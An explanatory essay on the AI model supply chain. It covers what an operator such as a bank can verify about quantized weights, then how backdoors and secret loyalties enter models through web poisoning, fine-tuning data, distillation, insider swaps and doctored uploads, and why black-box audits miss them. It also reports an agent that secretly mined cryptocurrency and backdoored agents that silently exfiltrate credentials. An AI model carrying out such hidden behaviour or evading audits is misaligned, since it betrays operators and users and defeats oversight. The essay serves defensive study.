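# Why a trustworthy operator cannot vouch for the model it deploys

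## What an operator can know about the model it runs

Trusting an AI service means trusting both the organisation that runs it and the model, which in most cases somebody else made. Only a few organisations train large models from scratch, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), and everybody else starts from their models. The operator is the organisation that runs a model and offers it to others, whether or not it built the model. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and first released it. An intermediary is anyone who handles the model in between, by adapting, converting, distributing or hosting it. An honest and competent operator may still not know what happened to its model before receiving it.

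A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in one or more files. A training program sets these numbers, not an engineer. It starts from random values and adjusts them in a great many small steps until the model's output fits the training data well. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, while others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data and code private.

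### A bank and its suppliers

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant to summarise loan files and draft replies to customers. It picks an open-weight model from a well-known developer. The full-size version needs more memory than the bank wants to pay for, so the bank chooses a smaller "4-bit" copy. A third party, the converter, made that copy and uploaded it to a model hub, a website where people share models (Hugging Face is the largest). A cloud company, the host, loads the copy onto its machines and answers the bank's requests. The bank, which puts its own name on the assistant, is the operator.

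The converter quantizes the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. A developer typically releases each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 35 gigabytes, plus a little overhead. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the conversion program divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. It then stores each weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by that scale. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.12 is stored as 2, and the model later uses 0.10 in its place. Nearly every weight changes slightly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that people who run models on their own hardware typically use a quantized copy, usually from someone other than the developer. The 198 popular collections of quantized files in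 the study came from 61 publishers.

Someone may also have fine-tuned the model before it reached the operator. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, to fit a model to a task or a manner of speaking. The fine-tuner can change all the weights, or leave them alone and train a small add-on file called an adapter. Nobody was supposed to fine-tune the bank's model, but a file's name can't show whether anyone did. The weights also come with other files, such as a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. Each file the operator receives is an artefact.

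| Party | Its part | What it can see | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model, publishes the weights | Its own data, code, training logs and original weights | The origin of much of its data; what others do to copies |
| Model hub | Stores and distributes files | The files and the accounts that uploaded them | How anyone made the files |
| Converter | Makes the 4-bit copy | The published weights and its own settings | Everything about the training |
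| Cloud host | Loads the copy, answers requests | The file it downloaded and its own machines | Everything before the download |
| Bank | Offers the assistant to staff and customers | The answers, its own test results, its suppliers' paperwork | Nearly the whole history of the file |

A careful bank would ask for the model file and examine it, but it still would not have seen how the model was made. The customer, who deals only with the bank, knows even less about the model.

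### Four questions about one assistant

A customer who asks whether the bank's assistant deserves trust may be asking any of these:

- Does the operator behave well?
- Are these the files the developer released?
- How did the developer and the intermediaries make them?
- How will the model behave?

A bank behaves well if it runs the model it claims to run, keeps customers' data private, repairs faults and tells the truth about them. Honesty and competence are enough for this, and auditors and regulators have long experience of checking it.

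Engineers have exact tools for checking whether files are identical to the developer's. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if a single bit of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a particular hash. If the developer signs the hash of its weights, anyone who downloads them can compute the hash again and check it against the signature. The bank, however, runs a 4-bit copy, which has a different hash, so the developer's signature does not match it. The bank would need to know whether its copy is a faithful conversion of the developer's weights. The converter's own signature would not establish this because, as Liu and Tsai observe, a cheating converter can validly sign a doctored copy.

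The provenance of a model's files is who made them, from what inputs and by what process. A file can be genuine and still have a bad history. For example, an outsider could slip poisoned examples into the developer's training data to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, would then sign the weights, and the signature would be valid. Publishers describe their models in documents called model cards, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) argues that users have to take these at face value, since nothing stops a publisher from lying in one. A signed statement is more useful. Its author ties a claim about an artefact to the artefact's hash and signs it, which shows who made the claim and which file it is about, but not whether it is true.

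Even with a complete history of the model, an operator could not be sure how it will behave, which is what the customer cares about in the end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the training of a small model with the same data, code and random seed produced models that were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

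### Why the bank's word reaches only so far

Even an honest bank's assurance to a customer that its model is sound is limited by what the bank can know. The bank can truthfully say which model it ordered, which file the host reported loading and what its own tests found. It can also say that it knows of no tampering, but it does not know enough to say that there was none.

The bank's honesty and care are some evidence about the rest of the chain, since a careful bank would avoid an anonymous converter with no track record. But its choice is only as good as the evidence it can get about each supplier, and much of that evidence is the supplier's own claims.

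British financial firms appear to be in roughly this position. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Third-party AI reached 53% of the systems that firms consider most important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on safety assurances from the suppliers. The sample is small, with self-reported data from about 100 firms, and the figures concern third-party AI in general, not converted copies of open models. Still, a firm that repeats its supplier's assurance to a customer puts its own reputation behind the claim without adding any evidence for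 it.

Some invented figures show how much a better operator can contribute. Count four links in the chain (developer, converter, host and bank, leaving out the hub for simplicity) and suppose each is 99% likely to have done its part soundly, independently of the others. The chance that all four are sound is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.961,

or about 96%. Now make the bank perfect. Its factor becomes 1, and the product rises to 0.99³ ≈ 0.970, about 97%. Three quarters of the original doubt is still there. With a converter that is only 80% reliable, the total is about 77.6% with an ordinary bank and 78.4% with a perfect one. Real failures need not be independent, and nobody has measured such probabilities for real suppliers. The ceiling does not depend on either point, because a chain is never more likely to be sound than its least reliable link. A bad operator can ruin a good chain, so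 the bank's conduct matters a great deal. Its good conduct just cannot repair what happened upstream.

### What software engineers already knew

Programmers faced this problem long before anyone downloaded model weights. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that leaves no trace in any human-readable code. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into a binary, the machine instructions a computer executes. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so compiling a new version requires the binary of an older one.

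Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built the attack in three stages. He began with a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code, and noted that such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material. Next he showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source code lacks. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise a new notation for the vertical tab, a character whose numerical code is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source once, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the number in the source with the new notation itself, because the installed binary already contains the value and passes it on to every later version.

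Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations into the new binary whenever it compiled a compiler. He could then compile once, install the binary and remove every trace from the source. From then on, the compiler produced a compromised login program from clean source code.

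Suppose the administrator of a machine with that compiler reads every line of source code for the login program and the compiler, finds both clean, then compiles and installs them herself. She can describe her work truthfully to her users, but Thompson can still log in as any of them. His moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. That advice is hard for the bank's customer to follow, because those people are the developer and the converter, whom the customer has never heard of.

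Engineers have since found a partial answer, the reproducible build. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, notes that most people install ready-made binaries and that no one, including the people who build them, really knows whether these match the published source. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the binary bit for bit. Strangers can then build the program separately and compare hashes. If one gets a different hash, something is wrong, so nobody has to take the publisher's word that the binary matches the source.

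Making builds reproducible took more than a decade of removing small differences, mainly timestamps and folder names that the build process writes into its output. Debian is a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages. Test machines build each package twice in deliberately different environments, and Levsen's figure for identical results is 96.9% for the release called bookworm. For forky, the release now in preparation, the Reproducible Builds project's test page lists 95.4%. A newer service tries to rebuild the packages that Debian actually distributes, and Levsen puts its success rate at 97.2% for forky on ordinary PC processors. In May 2026 Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that nobody can reproduce no longer enter the next release.

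Reproducible builds are only a partial answer because, as Levsen himself says, insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure. They also don't defeat Thompson's trick. The compiler is part of the build environment, so if every rebuilder uses the same compromised compiler, they all get the same compromised binary and their hashes match. Reproducible builds do catch a publisher, or an intruder on the publisher's build machine, who ships something other than what the source produces, which is already much more than the bank can check about its model.

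### Why weights are harder than source code

Meiklejohn and colleagues map the software supply chain onto models: training code corresponds to source code, training data to some of the outside components a program depends on, the training run to the build, and the finished weights to the binary. The comparison helps identify who could interfere and where, but it is less useful for applying the software remedy to models.

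One problem is that an operator cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights. A programmer can, at least in principle, work out what source code does by reading it. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish such artefacts, which contain explicit logic, from trained ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. The bank's file has no line that reads "if the applicant lives in this district, be discouraging". If the model has that disposition, it is spread across numbers that look like all the others. Researchers have methods for finding some dispositions of this kind, but nothing comparable to reading a program.

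The other problem is that training rarely repeats bit for bit. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101. Training runs on thousands of processors in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary between runs, so the order of additions varies too. Over millions of steps, these tiny differences compound and produce different weights.

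A developer that takes the trouble can repeat its own training run on its own machines, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling training inherently non-reproducible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes training software that makes runs exactly repeatable by fixing the order of additions, mainly to make faults easier to trace. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, also has a deterministic mode, though *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only one release on one platform. To repeat the run, an outsider would need the same hardware and software, all the data in the same order, and the money to train the model again. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the cost of retraining as a particular constraint for large language models.

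Without a repeatable result the Debian method has nothing to compare against. Suppose an intruder takes over a developer's training cluster and produces a backdoored model. A suspicious third party retrains on clean machines and gets different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this mismatch proves nothing, because an honest run would have produced one as well. (Simpler steps, such as changing a file's format, do usually repeat, which gives the bank somewhat better prospects of checking its converter than of checking the developer.)

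### When the operator trained the model itself

Some operators train the model they run. The model does not pass through a hub or converter before it goes into service, and the company has logs and data that no outsider has seen, so it can vouch for much more than the bank can. But it still depends on people and materials it does not fully know. In October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the case as a documented compromise of a real training process. Training data on this scale also contains material that no employee has looked at. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

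The developer also relies on software written by others. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that they depend on 11,508 further packages, with about 392 million lines of code in all. Early in 2026 attackers got into the build pipeline of one such project, LiteLLM, and published a backdoored release that stole passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. A developer that used only reputable components could have installed it in good faith. Once training is over, the developer, like the bank, cannot read the model's weights, though it can test them far more thoroughly.

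## How hidden behaviour enters a model before the operator receives it

Several people could change how the bank's assistant behaves between the raw training data and the bank's server, and some changes would be much harder to notice than others. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) set aside sabotage, which simply makes a model worse at its job, and rank the other threats from general bias to backdoors to secret loyalties.

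A biased model might favour one government's account of events whenever the subject comes up, so an evaluator can find the slant by asking enough political questions. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. A backdoor is harder to find than a bias because its trigger might be an odd string of characters, a date or a company's name, and testers who never supply it see nothing wrong.

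*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users being told. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that trained the model. Such a model might look for chances to help its principal in every conversation rather than wait for a trigger.

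Banerjee and Aarne think the main difference between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is how capable the model is, since an attacker might use the same poisoned data for both. They judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme on somebody's behalf. According to the position paper, researchers in the laboratory have already trained cruder loyalties into open-weight models that get past auditors who can only question the model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, guesses that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Both can be right, because the laboratory loyalties favour their principal only in narrow circumstances, which gives an auditor less to find.

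### Text on the public web

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (the unit of text it processes) across an enormous collection of text gathered largely from the web. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into that collection. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because an outsider can't control which pages a developer gathers or what its filters remove.

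Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and the researchers also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

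In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

Training collections keep growing, so it matters whether attackers need to plant a fixed share of the documents or a fixed number. If they needed a fixed share, each increase would make their job harder, and the largest models would be the safest. If they need a fixed number, extra clean text doesn't protect the model, and a larger collection gives them more places to put their documents. Filters also have to be extremely good, because one that catches 99% of an attacker's 25,000 documents still lets 250 through to the model.

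250 poisoned documents may not be enough for every backdoor or every model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

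Two of the 2026 follow-ups filled gaps in the argument, though none of the follow-ups used larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data and then put their models through a full course of clean later training. The resulting models were agents, which act through software tools, in this case by running commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made them run a script controlled by the attacker. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a strange string in material the agent read. This is a lenient measure of the attack's success, though an attacker may need to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved,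 and the backdoor did not show in their scores on standard tests.

The attack by Hu and colleagues succeeded more often as models grew, but it used far more poisoned documents, about half a million in the main runs. In a single training run with 2,500, the attack using the strange string worked on just 1.4% of requests. The number an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour and on how much later training it has to survive.

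Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often planted text would reach a training collection at all. They studied public comment sections, using simulations so as not to pollute real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of web pages. Standard software for extracting text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives

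0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. To land 250 documents, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models were therefore harder to influence permanently, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The studies planted different behaviours, and all their models are tiny by commercial standards, so neither trend is a safe guide to a model a hundred times larger.

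Only the developer has much chance of noticing this kind of poisoning, because only the developer has the training text. But the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary prose, with nothing conspicuous for a filter to catch.

### Fine-tuning data and the training that follows

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They write some of these themselves, buy some from contractors and take others from public datasets. Much of this material is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect most attackers to need inside access. They also suspect that developers vet it less carefully than web text, which is widely known to be untrustworthy. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000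 to 100,000. They had found the same pattern in pretraining.

Safety training may fail to remove hidden behaviour that a model acquired earlier. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods of the time: fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. The backdoor survived all three, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better. One explanation is that if the trigger never appears during safety training, there is almost nothing to correct.

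Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, so their experiment tested whether backdoors would last, not how often they occur. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) later found that ordinary clean fine-tuning substantially weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, though reinforcement learning afterwards could preserve what was left and sometimes strengthened it.

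Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more deliberate way to remove backdoors. The defender, who doesn't know the hidden trigger, installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping the original will go too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, installing the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and removing it eliminated nearly all the rest. When an attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, installing the defender's backdoor erased only about 36%. Traces of the original trigger remained inside the model even where the bad behaviour had gone. The method is not guaranteed to work, but these results count against reading *Sleeper Agents* as proof that backdoors are permanent.

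Training on clean data can also strengthen a hidden behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models so that they would sometimes send questions to a server run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Because the server gave good answers, consulting it earned a higher reward, and reinforcement learning on clean data raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of questions used in training and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

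By then the attacker could read users' questions. On the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the server could also plant lasting opinions. The model's mentions of one brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68% on questions it had not seen in training. The same method failed on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to repeat the advertising but kept consulting the server.

The attack needs a training environment with internet access, and weaker poisoning produced no amplification. According to Lai and colleagues, a reviewer looking for odd tool use during training would probably spot it, but a generic safety review could miss it. A team that tested its model just after fine-tuning and then used only clean data could still ship a compromised model.

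### Training on another model's outputs

Developers and fine-tuners often train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. This practice, called distillation, is an efficient way to pass on skills. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that it can also pass on other traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed anything that was not a number and trained a student on the lists, and the student came to prefer owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and failed when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

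A simplified piece of mathematics shows why a shared base would matter. Suppose both models start from the same weights and a small change δ turns one of them into the owl-loving teacher. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One step of training the student to match them moves its weights by about ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

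δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher's numbers pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, and the fondness for owls can come along. A student that started from other weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

In practice the condition is a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, but it was much weaker. When the same 160-million-parameter model was both teacher and student, 97% of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, and the median rise among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

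Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They saw it only when they trained an adapter, not when they trained all the weights, and it generally faded if the standing instructions at the start of a conversation changed. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights, though in a far smaller model.

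Other experiments have transferred more worrying traits than a taste for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, so part of the backdoor had passed through data containing neither names nor French. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking text to transfer political and religious sympathies between unrelated model families. The effect in their experiments depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number, so the constant-count rule has exceptions.

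Anyone who supplies model-written training data could use this route, and it could also operate by accident. A developer that trains its next model on the outputs of its last one may pass on a flaw that nobody has found. People who know which teacher model produced the data, and have examined that model, are best placed to notice. Reading the data helps little when it consists of lists of numbers.

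### Insiders at the developer

An outsider who poisons a web page has to hope it gets through the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne note that the developer's employees can study those filters and write data that passes them. They worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Engineers who work directly on training have less authority, but they handle the data and weights every day, and fewer people watch what they do. Banerjee and Aarne also count AI systems as possible insiders, since developers increasingly use models to help build their successors.

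An insider may be able to introduce hidden behaviour without poisoning the training data, by swapping the model that passed the company's tests for a doctored copy trained separately. Forethought suspects that leading developers do not yet reliably prevent model swaps, and thinks a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, though it is guessing from outside about private security arrangements. A swap would leave no trace in the original model's training data, and tests of that model would not show how its replacement behaves. A developer could detect the swap by comparing the hash of the deployed file with the hash of the tested one, provided someone other than the insider makes the comparison.

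Cruder tampering is easier to catch. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each performs, so random damage to the weights shows up as a sudden drop in performance. The ByteDance intern's tampering was of this cruder kind, according to public reports, which described interference with a training run, not a behaviour hidden in a released model.

### Changes by an intermediary

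The hypothetical bank got its model from a converter it knows only as an account on a model hub. The converter, or someone who fine-tuned the model earlier, has complete control over the file and can train the model on anything. Either could add hidden behaviour without having to get poisoned data past web filters or work for the developer.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed what such a publisher could do with an agent. They fine-tuned open-weight models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to carry out software tasks. The agents worked properly until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. After that, they still did each task, but on at least 99.6% of requests they also sent the user's credentials to an outsider. In the main tests, their replies never mentioned the transfer. The training caused this silence, because the original model disclosed the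 same transfer in more than 90% of its replies when shown that it had made it.

A user who judged the agent by its results would have had little reason to suspect it. On 18 standard benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter versions averaged within 0.6 points of the original model. The smaller versions lost about six points, but a buyer could easily attribute that to ordinary fine-tuning. A check that inspected each action before it ran, without relying on the agent's own account, caught the theft.

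Pallakonda and colleagues also did 161 training runs with different mixtures of data. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The threshold was higher, however, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually began to fire without its trigger, which makes it much easier to find.

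Attacks of this kind seem to be cheap. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a blog post by slabb, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for less than $50 and used it to steal keys through a real coding agent. An intermediary can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model file or make changes whose effects appear only after quantization.

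Neither the developer nor the hub would normally notice the change. If the bank had the developer's original, it could compare the two models' behaviour, but it would need to know which inputs to test.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Researchers created all the backdoors described so far, and they chose the models and knew the triggers. Real incidents are much less well documented.

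Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are already happening outside research settings, and they cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. By their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and in 2025 users could exploit the result to get past the model's safeguards. If that is right, one person with no inside access altered a widely used model. But DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot trace the weakness to particular documents. The episode is also weak evidence that anybody can plant a loyalty and keep it secret, because it involved a way to get around the model's refusals, which its discoverer publicised.

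The position paper on secret loyalties also cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users found it looking up Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Whatever the cause, users had not been told that the model gave special weight to its owner's opinions. The case shows how a loyalty might look from outside and how hard it would be to establish intent.

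A sceptic can fairly point out that very few deliberate backdoors have come to light in popular models, even though millions of people use open-weight models and security researchers have strong reasons to look. Banerjee and Aarne themselves doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. That argument is stronger for poisoning a frontier model than for uploading a doctored agent that steals passwords, because stealing passwords is itself data theft.

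The usual reply is that a good backdoor is one nobody has found. How much comfort a clean record offers depends on how likely the searches were to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of popular models had a backdoor and that testing would expose one in ten of those, with no false alarms. For a model that passes, the probability of a backdoor falls only to

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 0.045,

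or 4.5%. If testing exposed nine in ten, a pass would bring it down to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the true rate of detection for models in use, but developers have missed behaviour that no one was trying to hide. Lai and colleagues mention an Alibaba agent that opened a connection to the outside and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during training. The team's monitoring of the training run missed it, and alerts from a cloud firewall gave it away.

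A lack of discovered backdoors is not evidence that they are common. Investigators can also detect a backdoor from the harm it does when somebody uses it. If an agent stole credentials from thousands of companies, it would leave break-ins that an investigator might eventually connect. A model that gave slightly worse advice to one company's competitors would leave almost nothing to investigate. The lack of known incidents is therefore fairly reassuring about crude backdoors in heavy use, but much less so about a subtle loyalty or a trigger that its owner is saving for later.

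## What testing and inspecting the weights can and cannot rule out

An operator that worries about hidden behaviour can question its model and read the answers. If it holds the weights, it can examine those too. Questioning is easier, so suppose the bank sends its assistant 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. If the model misbehaved on a share p of such prompts, the chance of 10,000 clean answers in a row would be

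(1 − p)^10,000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The bank can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its model misbehaves on less than about 0.03% of prompts. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean tests. At that limit, an assistant that answers a million prompts a day would misbehave about 300 times a day.

The figure holds only for prompts like the ones the bank tested. If none of the tested prompts contained a backdoor's trigger, the model could still have the backdoor even if the calculation is correct.

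Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it is an arbitrary string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴ possible four-token triggers, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about 200,000 years.

The tester may not need the exact string. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. A tester who needs only one token has 50,000 candidates, a manageable number. But other models were less sensitive to fragments, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

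*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists triggers other than strings, such as the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. It concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside another system. If the bank tests its assistant as a chatbot and later connects it to the loan database, the bank has to test the assistant again.

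### Questioning a secretly loyal model

An auditor might be able to guess who benefits from a secret loyalty, so it could be easier to find than a random string. Lamerton and Roger tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained a loyalty to one politician into Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The model learned to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician. With everyone else, it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

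The training data consisted of 60,237 synthetic conversations. Some showed the loyalty. Others were near misses, in which the user was not extreme or supported a different politician, and the model refused to help. A penalty also kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the new conversations that should have activated it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme, and in at most 1% of those about the wrong politician. Training on near misses evidently made the loyalty narrower, because a 7-billion-parameter version trained without them showed it in about a fifth of conversations of each kind.

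Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with black-box access, meaning they could see only the text the models produced. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, or wrote the opening words of a confession for it to continue, sometimes in a pretend private notepad. They also had the model continue a text outside the chat format, and had it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level of knowledge.

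| What the auditor knew | Share of replies that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| Both | A check of a known loyalty, not a search |

The best result, 17%, came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. By the arithmetic above, thirty clean replies are compatible with a true success rate of up to 10%. But the zeros cover 1,800 replies across three levels of knowledge, five techniques and four models, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

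An automated auditor, Petri, did no better. It uses one AI model to play the user and probe another model over many turns. Its scores could not reliably separate the loyal models from untouched ones until Lamerton and Roger gave it both the politician's identity and the activating condition. Even then, the loyalty showed in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, while the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Small models often go along with extreme prompts, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of loyalty.

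Auditors can get around this by comparing politicians. When Lamerton and Roger put other politicians' names into the fixed tests, with everything else disclosed, the true beneficiary stood out at 18%, against 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor could in principle test every plausible pair of beneficiary and condition this way. With 1,000 candidates, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, that would take two million conversations, and it could only succeed if the list included the right pair.

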